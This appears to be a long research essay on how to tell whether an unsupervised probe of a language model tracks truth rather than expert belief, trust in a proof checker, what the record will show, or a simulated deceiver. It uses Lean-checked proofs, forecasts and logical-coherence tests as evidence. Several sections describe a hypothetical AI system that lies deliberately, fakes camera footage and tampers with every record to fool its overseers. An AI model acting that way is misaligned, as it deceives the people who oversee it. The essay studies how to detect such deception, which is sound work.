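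The label must also claim no more than the theorem that Lean checked. In December 2026 OpenAI disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, according to which any smooth space that matches the four-dimensional sphere continuously also matches it smoothly. The Lean proof establishes that one counterexample exists, but GeekRadar notes that it does not cover the accompanying papers' result that there are infinitely many. OpenAI also gave a second argument for the disproof, which has no Lean proof yet, according to *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!* (Morrison, 2026). Lean therefore provides a machine-checked label for "Is the conjecture true?" but not for "Are there infinitely many counterexamples?"

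Leech and colleagues estimate the computing cost very roughly at $100 to $1,000 per result. But the model solved only 372 of about 4,000 problems, and only 42% of those results came with a complete Lean proof. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, each machine-checked answer to a famous problem cost about $2,600 to $26,000, not counting the work of writing the Lean proofs. Five such labels would still cost little compared with training a large model. Results without a Lean proof are a little riskier. Within four days of the release, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14.

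### What experts had expected

A proved statement can distinguish truth from prior expert belief only if experts expected it to be false. Such statements used to be rare. A 2018 post on Computational Complexity, a blog by two computer scientists, observed that the field had seen surprising proofs since the early 1990s, but that the theorems themselves "surprised no one". The 2026 results include more surprises, although the two most prominent disproofs are not the best examples.

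One such question is whether the polynomial Hirsch conjecture is true. A polytope is a flat-sided solid in any number of dimensions, and a path along its edges connects any two of its corners. The conjecture was that the shortest such path never has more edges than some fixed polynomial in the numbers of dimensions and sides. OpenAI disproved it in November 2026 with a Lean-checked proof. Huiberts recalls in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that before the disproof, some researchers expected the conjecture to be true, some expected it to be false, and most would not have bet either way. Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, describes an online collaboration that began in 2010 and tried to prove or disprove it. A feature that tracks expert belief should therefore have given the conjecture a probability close to 50%, so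 the label is little evidence against that feature.

The smooth Poincaré conjecture seems similar. There is no clear record of a consensus among topologists, and many had spent years looking for counterexamples. One of OpenAI's two arguments follows a program that Morrison had helped develop.

Matrix multiplication is a much better example. The number of steps needed to multiply two n-by-n tables of numbers grows roughly as n to the power ω, and computer scientists had tried to determine ω since the late 1960s. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls colleagues expressing "extreme confidence" that ω is 2. Aaronson doubted it because he saw no strong argument either way. In November OpenAI proved that ω is 9/4.

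The exponential time hypothesis (ETH) is another good case. It held that the time needed to solve 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of switches. In October OpenAI refuted it with a Lean-checked proof, and Anthropic then released its own refutation. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) lists several results that researchers had derived from ETH about the difficulty of other problems. Their reliance on ETH suggests that most of them expected it to hold, though people can rely on an assumption without believing it.

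By contrast, the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture would not help distinguish the truth feature from the expert-belief feature, because both would have given the right answer. The conjecture implies that quantum computers have no large advantage on a certain class of problems. An AI system proved it in November, and Aaronson (2026) wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* that most people in the field had not believed in such an advantage.

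More statements are easy to find. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists 103 groups of results in computer science, combinatorics and related fields, and marks which ones have a Lean proof. One result is a way to multiply n-digit numbers in fewer than about n log n steps. Arnold Schönhage and Volker Strassen conjectured in 1971 that this was impossible.

All of this assumes that the model's training data end before the result came out. Afterwards, experts change their minds and write about it, so the expert-belief feature also gives the right answer. This can happen quickly; for example, *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reported a simpler refutation only a month after the first ones.

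### Choosing among three candidates

Suppose three candidates, A, B and C, all do well on easy questions, and the model's training data end in September 2026. The table shows made-up outputs for each candidate, read as the probability of "yes", on five questions that were still open then.

| Question | Earlier opinion | Trusted answer | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Is ω equal to 2? | Mostly yes | No | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
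| 2. Can 3-SAT be solved in less than exponential time? | Mostly no | Yes | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 3. Can n-digit numbers be multiplied in fewer than about n log n steps? | Mostly no | Yes | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 4. Is the polynomial Hirsch conjecture true? | Divided | No | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 5. Is the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture true? | No clear consensus | No | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Candidate A is consistent with all five labels. B tracks earlier expert opinion, and each of the first three labels contradicts it. C seems to track whatever would make a problem easier to solve, so the labels on questions 1 and 4 contradict it. The first label alone would have eliminated both B and C.

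If question 2 asked whether ETH is true and question 3 asked whether n log n steps are necessary, all five correct answers would be "no", and a candidate that classifies every unproved claim as false would get a perfect score.

We can also compare how probable each candidate made the five labels. For A this is 0.9⁵, or 0.59. For B it is 0.1³ × 0.5², or 0.00025, and for C it is 0.1² × 0.9² × 0.5, or about 0.004. If the three started out equally likely to be right, A now has a probability of about 99%. With only the Hirsch and Poincaré labels, A would have 73% and B 23%. Question 1 is therefore more useful for choosing between the candidates than either of the two more famous disproofs.

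The outputs for A are optimistic, because they require the model to encode answers that nobody had published. A model trained on decades of papers by people who expected ω to be 2 may encode the same expectation. Its truth feature would then output "yes" to question 1, and the correct label would eliminate that feature. If all three candidates fail, the researcher at least learns that something is wrong. But if the model encodes no answers and the candidates' outputs are independent coin flips, there is a 9% chance that at least one candidate gets all five questions right.

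The model that found the proofs is the most likely to encode the answers, but only its developer can probe it. Other researchers could put a proof in the prompt of a model they can probe, have it work through the proof, and then apply the probes. However, the presence of a proof would hint that the result is true, since a person who saw it might believe the result without following the argument.

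A better question may be whether the proof itself is correct. Researchers could take Lean proofs that people find very hard to follow, change an essential step in half of them, and run the checker on all of them. This would label many proofs as correct or incorrect with little effort. A person who can't follow the proofs couldn't tell which ones were altered, but a capable model might.

Researchers can also prepare new statements, ask experts to predict whether each is true, and only then have an AI system look for Lean-checked proofs. Unpublished results remain usable for later models. Computational Complexity mentions a precedent, in which the complexity theorist Ryan Williams estimated the probability of several open statements, including 20% for P = NP. The blog's author thought this was almost 20 points too high. Because experts can disagree, a researcher should ask several.

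### A feature that follows the checker

A perfect score on these questions does not identify the truth feature, because a feature that tracks what a person would believe after seeing Lean's output also passes every test. That feature is a version of the checked-belief feature, so more proofs won't rule it out.

Models may have more reason to represent this feature from now on. Huiberts believes the Hirsch disproof because it has a Lean proof, without having looked at the argument. Aaronson now assumes that any proof released by OpenAI or Anthropic is correct unless there is information to the contrary. As more people write this way, predicting their beliefs will more often require predicting what a checker accepts.

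Mistranslated statements could help a little in distinguishing the truth feature from a feature for trust in the proof checker. Lean's natural numbers have no negative values, so its subtraction gives 0 for 2 − 3. A theorem that is true under this convention can be false when a reader takes the minus sign in the ordinary way. A researcher could build questions in which Lean accepts the formal proof, but the English version is false even though it sounds like the same statement. The truth feature should output "no" for the English version, while the trust feature should output "yes". However, a feature that tracks what people would believe after also checking the translation would also output "no", so these questions would not rule it out.

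### From mathematics to other claims

The probed model may also represent formal and ordinary claims differently. If a probe works on Lean code, that is only weak evidence that it works on English sentences, so the researcher should at least ask every question in both forms and check whether the answers match.

No published experiment appears to have trained truth probes on proof-checked statements and then tested them on everyday claims. The studies of transfer between tasks described earlier come closest, and their results are mixed. Canavan and colleagues found that labels about numbers helped to detect malware much more in the larger model than in the smaller one, and Ying and colleagues found both general and specialized directions. Transfer from mathematics to everyday claims is therefore possible but not assured.

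A failure of transfer would be especially hard to notice if truth and human belief mix differently by subject. Consider four candidates:

| Candidate | On mathematics | On an AI system's plans and motives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Truth | Truth |
| 2 | Truth | Expert belief |
| 3 | Expert belief | Truth |
| 4 | Expert belief | Expert belief |

Labels from proofs can eliminate candidates 3 and 4, but they can't separate candidate 1 from candidate 2, however many statements the researcher uses. Easy questions about plans can't separate them either. Planted flaws in programs come closer to separating them, since they involve deception about something practical. But a person who plants a flaw knows only that it exists, and a question about why an AI system wrote a piece of code has no proof or output to check.

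## Predictions that resolve later and new experiments

No proof can show whether a new drug will pass its trial, or whether a program will send customers' data to an outside server next year. Time or an experiment will provide the answer. Nobody knows it when the candidates give their outputs, so a probe that tracks current expert opinion can't benefit from the result. To use such questions, a researcher would proceed as follows:

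1. Write down the questions, with a rule for deciding each answer.
2. Run every candidate on the questions and store the outputs where nobody can change them.
3. Wait for the events, or run the experiments.
4. Score the stored outputs against the results.

The researcher must fix each probe's orientation, layer and calibration before the second step. Changing them later would let the researcher adjust a favorite candidate to fit the results.

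A model can only estimate the outcome of a future event, so for these questions the truth feature should output the model's own probability of "yes", and the human-belief feature should output the probability an informed person would give. CCS pushes outputs towards 0 or 1 even when the model's own probability is close to neither, so a researcher should first calibrate the probes on questions that have already resolved.

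### Scoring the probabilities

A forecast's logarithmic score is log₂ of the probability it gave to what happened. The difference between two candidates' scores is the evidence, in bits, for one over the other, and each bit doubles the odds.

Suppose the truth feature outputs 0.9 and a rival outputs 0.6. If the event happens, the odds in favor of the truth feature grow by a factor of 1.5, or 0.58 bits. If it doesn't, they shrink by a factor of four, or two bits. When 0.9 is the right probability, the average gain per question is

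0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.4) ≈ 0.33 bits

Moving from even odds to 20 to 1 takes log₂ 20, or 4.3 bits, so about 14 independent questions are enough on average. With so few questions, results vary by chance, and 14 produce odds of at least 20 to 1 only 58% of the time. Reaching those odds 95% of the time takes 34 questions.

The number depends heavily on how far apart the candidates are.

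| Truth feature (correct) | Rival | Bits per question | Questions for 20-to-1 odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 2.54 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.53 | 9 |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.33 | 14 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.05 | 82 |
| 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.03 | 139 |

Most forecasting studies use the Brier score instead, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better. In the example, the truth feature would average 0.09 and the rival 0.18. The Brier score doesn't convert directly into odds, but it limits the effect of one bad output. Under the logarithmic score, a probe that gives a probability of 0.999 to an event that doesn't happen loses about ten bits, which is enough to eliminate a truth feature that is merely overconfident.

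These calculations assume that the outcomes are independent. Suppose that ten questions all depend on who wins an election, and that both candidate features give the same probabilities as before. If the expected party wins, all ten questions resolve "yes". Multiplying the ten factors of 1.5 gives odds of 58 to 1, but the researcher has observed only one event, which supports odds of 1.5 to 1.

Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, point out that a forecaster can exploit this by guessing the winner of an even race and basing every other forecast on that guess. Half the time, the guess will be right and the forecaster will look extremely accurate. A probe that tracks one party's beliefs could beat the truth feature in the same way.

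A standard approximation from survey statistics covers the cases in between. If questions come in groups of m, such as several about the same election, and outcomes within a group have a correlation of r, the number of questions required grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)r. With groups of ten, a requirement of 14 questions rises to 27 at a correlation of 0.1, 77 at 0.5 and 140 at 1.

### Forecasts of world events

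Later outcomes favor the truth feature over an expert-belief feature only if the model's own probabilities are better than the experts'. The Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark, ForecastBench, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. It draws some questions from data series, such as share prices, and others from prediction markets. In *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, the institute reported a superforecaster lead of 0.017 Brier points and projected parity for November 2026.

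Several systems likely matched superforecasters sooner. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, the leading system in mid-2026, from the company Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters (p = 0.41), as were entries from xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's system was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions. However, the human forecasts date from 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment for the different questions.

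*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a similar result from a more direct contest. Ten professional forecasters from the platform Metaculus beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference indistinguishable from luck (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals led by about 20 points.

A model can be as accurate as human forecasters without making the same forecasts, but it may also reach that accuracy by copying theirs. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices in its prompt, and that nobody has checked whether the leading systems do the same. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the answer, but the objection matters for truth probes because a market price measures human belief. If the prompt contains a market price, the human-belief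 feature can simply repeat it, and the model's own probability may follow it closely. Paleka and colleagues add that training data can also contain old market forecasts. Candidates should therefore be compared on questions that have no market.

### Predictions of experiments

Experiments let the researcher choose the subject and often get an answer sooner. Models have also beaten experts by wider margins at predicting some kinds of experimental results than at forecasting events.

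Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, took 200 recent abstracts from neuroscience papers and wrote a second version of each with a different result. Their test, BrainBench, is to identify the original, and a language model's choice is the version whose text it predicts better. Models averaged 81.4%, compared with 63.4% for 171 neuroscientists and 66.2% when only the fifth of respondents with the highest self-rated expertise on each question were counted. Which questions were hard for models correlated only 0.15 with which were hard for the experts, compared with 0.75 between models, so the truth feature and an expert-belief feature could disagree often.

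*Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) reports that models trained on text written backwards also did very well on BrainBench. A high score may therefore reflect statistical patterns in how papers describe results rather than beliefs about the brain.

The advantage doesn't extend to every field or question format. In *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026), models predicted 405 results in physics, biology and chemistry, many as numbers or free text. They were right 14–26% of the time, against about 20% for experts. Experts' accuracy rose from about 5% to about 80% as they rated outcomes more predictable, while the models' accuracy stayed near 20% whatever their stated confidence. The newest models tested included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, so the result may not hold for current models. If a truth feature were as poorly calibrated as the models tested, a score of 0.9 would not correspond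 to a 90% chance of being right, and the estimate of 14 questions would be far too low.

AI experiments are a particularly convenient source of labels because a computer can run many of them in hours. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could predict which of two research ideas had done better in a published comparison. GPT-4.1 scored close to chance until they finetuned it on 6,000 earlier pairs, and it then scored 77% on 1,585 newer ones. On 45 pairs about language processing, their system scored 64.4%, while majority votes of five experts scored 48.9%. The difference is only seven pairs, and choosing the best expert on each topic in hindsight would have reduced it to two.

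Finetuning therefore matters for the probes too, because the original GPT-4.1 may not have represented the answers in a usable form. If it didn't, no candidate from it would have predicted them. Information in the prompt can also help. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) finds that knowledge from earlier experiments raises the rank correlation between predicted and actual results by 0.27 within the same research environment.

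Current models still predict fairly well without such records. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026), models proposed changes to machine-learning programs and predicted the effect of each change before seeing the result. Over 269 changes, the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, got the direction right 82% of the time, and its predictions accounted for about half of the variation in outcomes. It was much better on some tasks than others, and all five models underestimated large effects. The study did not include human forecasters, so we can't tell how much of this accuracy goes beyond what experts would have predicted. Progress is also gradual, since *TasteVal* (2026) reports that a scaled measure of models' errors in predicting experimental scores has fallen by about 0.05 a year since GPT-4 Turbo.

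### Probing a forecaster's activations

All the results so far concern what models write or the probability they assign to a text. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) also examines a model's internals. The study fitted probes to an 8-billion-parameter model trained for forecasting, to predict whether its answer will turn out to be correct. The labels came from events that had since resolved.

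The main probe ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one 76% of the time, no better than the model's written probabilities. But the probe's confidence differed from the actual success rate by an average of only 4.4 percentage points, compared with 9.3 for the written probabilities. Answers to which the model gave a 93% probability were right only 70% of the time. Probes on two general-purpose models, GLM-4.7-Flash and GLM-4.5-Air, were also much better calibrated than those models' written probabilities.

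Activations can therefore contain better-calibrated probabilities than a model's text, which is encouraging for scoring candidates this way. Probes that read the end of the prompt ranked answers about as well as those that read later positions, so recording a candidate's output may not require waiting for the model to reason.

The study doesn't test the choice between truth and human belief, because Sarfati and colleagues trained their probes on outcomes instead of using a few outcomes to choose among unsupervised candidates. Some of the probes' success could also come from detecting whether a news article in the prompt contained the answer, since the forecasting model was right 86–94% of the time when one did and 26–33% of the time otherwise. People can detect that too, so such questions would not separate the truth feature from the human-belief feature.

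### Using events that have already happened

Researchers can avoid waiting by using events that happened after a model's training data end. If the data stop in January, the results of a June election are new to the model, but anybody can look them up. This is a form of backtesting, which tests a forecaster on past events as if they hadn't happened yet.

As with the mathematical results, the method fails if information about the outcome leaks into the model, because the human-belief feature can then reflect the outcome too.

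Even a partial leak can remove much of the evidence that an outcome provides. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) models a leak as moving a forecast a fraction w of the way towards the outcome, which reduces its Brier score by a fraction w(2 − w). Suppose the forecast was 0.6 without the leak and the event happened, giving a Brier score of 0.16. A leak that moves the forecast halfway to the outcome, to 0.8, cuts the score by three quarters, to 0.04. If the same leak also moves the truth feature from 0.9 to 0.95, the evidence that a "yes" gives for the truth feature over the forecast falls from 0.58 bits to 0.25.

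The usual check for leakage compares a model's accuracy on events before and after its training cutoff. Zhang and Stadie show that this check can't isolate leakage, because models also legitimately know more about periods close to the cutoff. For five leading models, they examined only ForecastBench questions that resolved after each model's cutoff. Four did better on the earlier of these questions, which the usual check would have counted as leakage. They recommend looking for a sudden jump in accuracy at a known cutoff, or comparing the model with a similar one whose training data end earlier.

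Paleka and colleagues describe several less obvious leaks:

- **The selection of questions.** If someone in 2025 tests a model on "Will Queen Elizabeth live to be 100?", the answer must be "no", since she would have reached that age only in 2026 and the test needs a known answer.
- **Search results.** A search for "Wuhan" limited to pages from before December 2018 prominently returned the city's virology institute, which became widely known only during the pandemic.
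- **The stated cutoff.** A version of GPT-4o had a stated cutoff of October 2023. After a prompt that gave November instead, it named the date of a presidential meeting that month, although it may have guessed.

Telling the model to ignore what it learned later doesn't help. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) explains that models can't reliably identify when they learned something. The instruction also wouldn't remove the information from the activations that a probe reads. The safest approach is to download a model's weights and use only events after its release, without a search tool, because the weights can't contain information about those events.

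Researchers can also train models only on older text. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) and *DatedGPT* (2026) describe series of models with successive cutoffs, and *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a model with a much earlier cutoff. With the 1913 model, we could label questions that nobody could answer at the time, such as whether a major European war would start the following year. But these models are small. The largest in the yearly series has 4 billion parameters, and an attempt to scale up a model of 19th-century text to 13 billion let in later knowledge. If a small model has learned nothing that the people who wrote its training text didn't know, its truth feature and human-belief feature will give the same answers.

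### Delays, rare events and unanswered questions

Labels from predictions arrive slowly, and the quickest ones may not be the most useful. According to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, only a fraction of ForecastBench's questions have resolved, and these are disproportionately the ones with the shortest time horizons. A probe that predicts next month's share prices may not be the right one for predicting a policy's effects over ten years. A label that takes five years may also come too late, since a probe fitted to one model's activations doesn't work on the next model's.

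Market prices are available earlier than final outcomes and are less noisy, but they would be unsuitable labels for choosing a truth feature because they measure human belief. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) reports that models learned better from prices in busy markets than from final outcomes, because a single outcome depends partly on chance.

Disasters are rare, so each question about whether one will happen provides little information. Suppose the truth feature correctly assigns each of several risky plans a 5% chance of disaster, while a rival assigns 1%. Each plan then provides 0.06 bits of evidence on average, so reaching 20-to-1 odds takes about 73 plans, three or four of which would end in disaster. A small-scale experiment or a simulation can provide such labels more safely, but someone then has to show that the result carries over to the real plans.

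Other questions never resolve. If a company rejects a plan because one probe predicts harm, nobody learns what the plan would have done. Later events may also never reveal why an AI system made a particular choice.

### What happened and what the record shows

Even a prompt label only records what somebody measured. Models learn largely from reports, so they may have a feature for what the record will show, separate from the one for what is true. This record feature matches every label taken from the record, right or wrong, just as the human simulator matches every label given by the person it simulates. More labels from the same source therefore can't provide evidence against it.

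Company accounts, for example, can be revised after a question about them has resolved. Paleka and colleagues mention that in 2002 Enron drastically revised its earnings for 1998–2001, and that many databases no longer contain the original figures. A question about whether the company's profit in 2000 passed some threshold could have resolved "yes" in 2001 and "no" a year later. Under the 2001 label, a probe that correctly answered "no" would have been scored as wrong.

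The benchmarks of research results have the same problem. BrainBench takes its labels from the original abstracts, and Luo and colleagues note that individual studies may not replicate. Wen and colleagues had people check their labels against the papers, and the rate of newly found errors fell from 11% to 2.5% over four rounds. This corrected mistakes in copying results from the papers, but not mistakes in the papers themselves. The task on which models far outperformed the annotators in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* was guessing bloggers' genders from their writing. The labels were the genders the bloggers had reported, so accuracy measures agreement with those reports.

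A second measurement can separate some record features from the truth. Suppose the vault with the diamond has a scale under the pedestal as well as a camera. The table shows what three features would output for "Will the diamond be in the vault at noon?"

| What happens | Truth feature | What the camera will show | What camera and scale together will show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
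| A thief takes it and fakes the camera footage | No | Yes | No |
| A thief takes it, fakes the footage and leaves an equal weight | No | Yes | Yes |

In the second case, a label based on the scale counts against the camera feature. If that feature gave a 95% chance that the diamond was there and the truth feature gave 5%, the label shifts the odds by 19 to 1 in favor of the truth feature. To find such cases, the researcher could also test each candidate on whether the camera will show the diamond. If a candidate's output for this question differs from its output for whether the diamond is there, a second measurement is worthwhile.

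The third column of outputs remains a problem. If the camera and the scale are each wrong 5% of the time, independently, both are wrong in only 1 of 400 cases, so the combined-record feature rarely differs from the truth. With each additional independent measurement, the two differ less often, and choosing the wrong feature does less harm on ordinary questions.

The benefit depends on the measurements failing for different reasons. Bansal and colleagues had two models separately implement the same 66 ideas. For 58 of them, the two results differed by less than a quarter of a standard deviation. Some of the larger differences exposed a fault, such as a program that stopped training early and fell back on a trivial prediction. But both versions used the same competition data, so an error in the data could have affected both results without making them differ.

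Deliberate tampering is harder to guard against, because whoever does it has a reason to make every measurement agree. An auditor can bring an instrument the AI system has never had access to, and a surprise inspection is better than one the system can predict. If the system can influence every instrument and every report about the diamond, outcome labels can't distinguish the truth feature from a feature that predicts what the record will show.

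## Signs inside the model that need no outside answer

If someone could have tampered with every record, and no proof or experiment can settle the question, any remaining evidence must come from the candidates themselves. Burns hoped for such evidence in the last of his four hypotheses. He described one test for a feature that tracks human belief and another for a feature that tracks what a deceptive AI system would say. Other researchers proposed checking the candidates against more rules of logic.

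### The uncertainty test

A superhuman model could answer some questions on which people have no opinion. On these questions, a human-belief feature should output about 0.5, while the truth feature should be close to 0 or 1. A researcher could run the candidates on such questions without knowing the answers, and reject any that stays near 0.5 while another is close to 0 or 1. If every candidate stays near 0.5, the model probably can't answer the questions either, and the test is inconclusive.

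The table shows invented outputs for three features. The third tracks a simulated AI agent that has all the model's information except the fact that the program is flawed.

| Question | Truth feature | Human-belief feature | Mistaken agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Does this program contain a hidden flaw? | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Of two similar compounds that nobody has made, does the first melt at a higher temperature? | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

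A reader of Burns's essay objected that people are often confident and wrong, especially when they think they have all the relevant information. The program's reviewers are an example, since they see no flaw and conclude that there is none. Burns replied that the researcher chooses the questions and can leave out any that people have an opinion on. The reader then agreed that the test might work.

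The chosen questions should also be ones to which an informed person would give about even odds. Most new drugs fail their trials, so an informed person would give an unfamiliar drug much less than a 50% chance, and a human-belief feature's output would look fairly confident.

The CCS loss already includes a version of this test, because a probe that outputs 0.5 for both statements in a pair has a loss of 0.25 on that pair. If people have no opinion on a fifth of the training questions, the human-belief feature's average loss is at least 0.05, which makes the search less likely to select it. But Canavan and colleagues' results on political opinions suggest that a probe that mostly tracks human belief could still be confident on questions where people have no view. Outputs near 0.5 on those questions are therefore stronger evidence against a candidate than confident outputs are for it.

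The mistaken agent passes this test, so eliminating it requires some other sign that its beliefs are not the model's own.

### Stricter logic

Incoherence is one possible sign that a candidate feature represents the beliefs of an agent the model simulates rather than the model's own. A model that constantly relies on its own beliefs benefits from removing contradictions among them, but it may use less computation on a simulated agent's beliefs. People similarly find it easier to tell the truth consistently than to keep a complicated lie consistent.

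CCS checks only negation. In 2023 Kaarel Hänni, writing for a group of alignment researchers, proposed checking a feature against every rule of inference. One such rule, modus ponens, lets us conclude Q from P and "P implies Q". If a probe gives each premise a probability of 0.9, it should give Q at least 0.8, because the chance that at least one premise is false is at most 20%.

Hess and Levine (2024), in *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs*, provide a general measure. They find the coherent set of probabilities p that is closest to the probe's outputs q, and use the remaining distance as the score:

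L*(q) = min Σ 2(pᵢ − qᵢ)², over all coherent p

For a statement and its negation, this equals the consistency term in the CCS loss. For compound statements, one requirement is that P(A) + P(B) = P(A and B) + P(A or B). The table applies the measure to three invented probes.

| Probe | A | B | A and B | A or B | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherent | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Incoherent | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.08 |
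| Undecided | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The coherent probabilities closest to the incoherent probe's outputs are 0.8, 0.7, 0.5 and 1. The undecided probe gets a perfect score, so the researcher has to check confidence separately.

Many other features are coherent too. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) gives the examples of being true in some other possible world and being believed by most Westerners. Whether the second is coherent depends on how the model represents it. Suppose 60% of people believe A, 60% believe B, and only 30% believe both. A feature that outputs "yes" for whatever a majority believes would output "yes" for A and for B but "no" for "A and B", which is incoherent. A feature that outputs the share of believers would give 0.6 for A, 0.6 for B, 0.3 for "A and B", and 0.9 for "A or B". These numbers are coherent, and such shares always will be if each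 person's beliefs are coherent.

The model's beliefs may not be very coherent. Farquhar and colleagues point out that even approximately coherent probabilities take a lot of computation. They suspect it is easier to build a superintelligence that could gain a decisive strategic advantage than one with a mostly coherent picture of the world.

### Tests on compound sentences

Burns worried that the models of the time handled "and" and "or" too poorly for a linear probe to be accurate on compound statements. Later results in *Probing the Geometry of Truth* partly confirm this. Supervised probes trained on simple statements also worked on compound ones in Llama-3.1-8B, but on several topics they did noticeably better with "and" than with "or".

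CCS shows a similar gap. With Llama 3 70B, probes fitted to simple answers about common misconceptions were right on 76% of simple answers, 75% of answers joined by "and", and 61% of answers joined by "or". Random probes scored 65%, 57% and 55%. The word "or" may have been part of the problem, since it can mean either "at least one" or "exactly one". A probe that labeled every simple statement correctly but only 61% of the "or" statements would break the rule for "or" 39% of the time, so even the truth feature would look incoherent.

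Implications are even harder to phrase. Hänni notes that English only subtly distinguishes "P and Q", "P implies Q" and "Q, supposing P", and suggests using a restricted set of sentences, such as claims that a famous building's height falls within some range. A height between 200 and 300 meters is also between 100 and 400 meters, so we know the first claim implies the second without looking up the height. Hänni's group had not run these experiments when the proposal came out.

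In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) measured coherence using supervised probes on 12 models. The probes read single statements and combinations of the form "Given x, P". Exact coherence was uncommon, but the median adjustment needed to reach it was small, from 0.015 to 0.062 across three subjects. Some of this coherence may come from the probes' training, because the labels for the combinations followed a logical truth table.

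Dies and colleagues also measure a belief's stability by telling the model to assume statements it doesn't reject. Stability is the share of those statements that leave the belief intact. In 83% of the combinations of model and subject, among beliefs held with equal confidence, the less stable ones shifted more when a user challenged them. Stability could be another way to compare candidates if a model's own beliefs turn out to be more stable than simulated ones, which the study did not test.

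Compound sentences already work well enough for the easier job of orienting a probe. Burns and colleagues proposed joining two statements from opposite groups with "and" and seeing which group the result falls into, which should be the false one. Bashkansky, Loughridge and Tang (2023) used this kind of logic in *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model* to make CCS fully unsupervised. The method can tolerate many errors because it only has to choose between two orientations. If each "and" statement falls into the false group 75% of the time, independently of the others, the majority of 25 such statements will identify that group correctly 99.7% of the time. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* still used the test labels to orient CCS in 2025.

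### The lie-prediction test

Burns's other test is for a candidate that represents what a misaligned AI system would say. Suppose two candidates remain, the truth feature and this deceiver feature, and researchers don't know which is which. The deceiver lies on exactly the questions where the two features differ. Burns hypothesized that researchers can make the simulated deceiver keep track of when it is lying, because it has to lie deliberately. Its lies should then be easier to predict from its own activations than from those of a simulated truthful system.

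Burns only sketched the measurement. One way to carry it out would be:

1. Collect questions on which the candidates disagree, and similar questions on which they agree.
2. Fill a prompt with questions answered according to one candidate, add a new question, and record the activations before the model answers. Do the same for the other candidate.
3. For each candidate, train a linear classifier to predict from the recorded activations whether the two candidates disagree on the new question.
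4. Test both classifiers on fresh questions. The candidate with the more accurate classifier is probably the deceiver.

The labels for the third step come from comparing the candidates, so nobody has to know the right answers. With 200 fresh questions, each accuracy has a standard error of about three percentage points, so a difference between 85% and 70% would be clear.

The questions in the first step must be closely matched. If the deceiver lies only about its own plans, both classifiers can succeed by recognizing that topic. The test assumes that one candidate is the truth feature and that the other's errors are lies. A simulated person who believes something false has no lie to keep track of, and neither does the mistaken agent in the table. Burns also assumed that the simulated deceiver doesn't know about the test.

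A less obvious difficulty is that a linear classifier can't detect disagreement from the candidates' two separate directions. The candidates disagree when exactly one outputs "yes", so the classifier needs another direction that represents this combination. In the deceiver's activations, that direction could be the record of lying that Burns had in mind. But Farquhar and colleagues' experiment with "Banana" and "Shed" suggests that models also form such directions for combinations of unrelated features, without deception. If both sets of activations contain a direction for the disagreement, the two classifiers will be about equally accurate.

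Some evidence suggests that lying uses specialized parts of a model. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) switched off attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text, one at a time in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Of the 84 heads in three layers, only a few mattered for lying. This supports Burns's assumption that deliberate lies leave a trace. However, the prompts stated an intention to lie, and a simulated deceiver that chooses when to lie may work differently.

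### Own knowledge and simulated knowledge

Farquhar and colleagues listed three results that would make them substantially more optimistic about unsupervised consistency methods:

- a mechanistic demonstration that a model encodes its own knowledge differently from simulated knowledge
- an unsupervised loss whose logical structure gives a strong reason to expect it to find the model's own knowledge
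- an objective way to tell whether the model's own knowledge is among the features that a search has found

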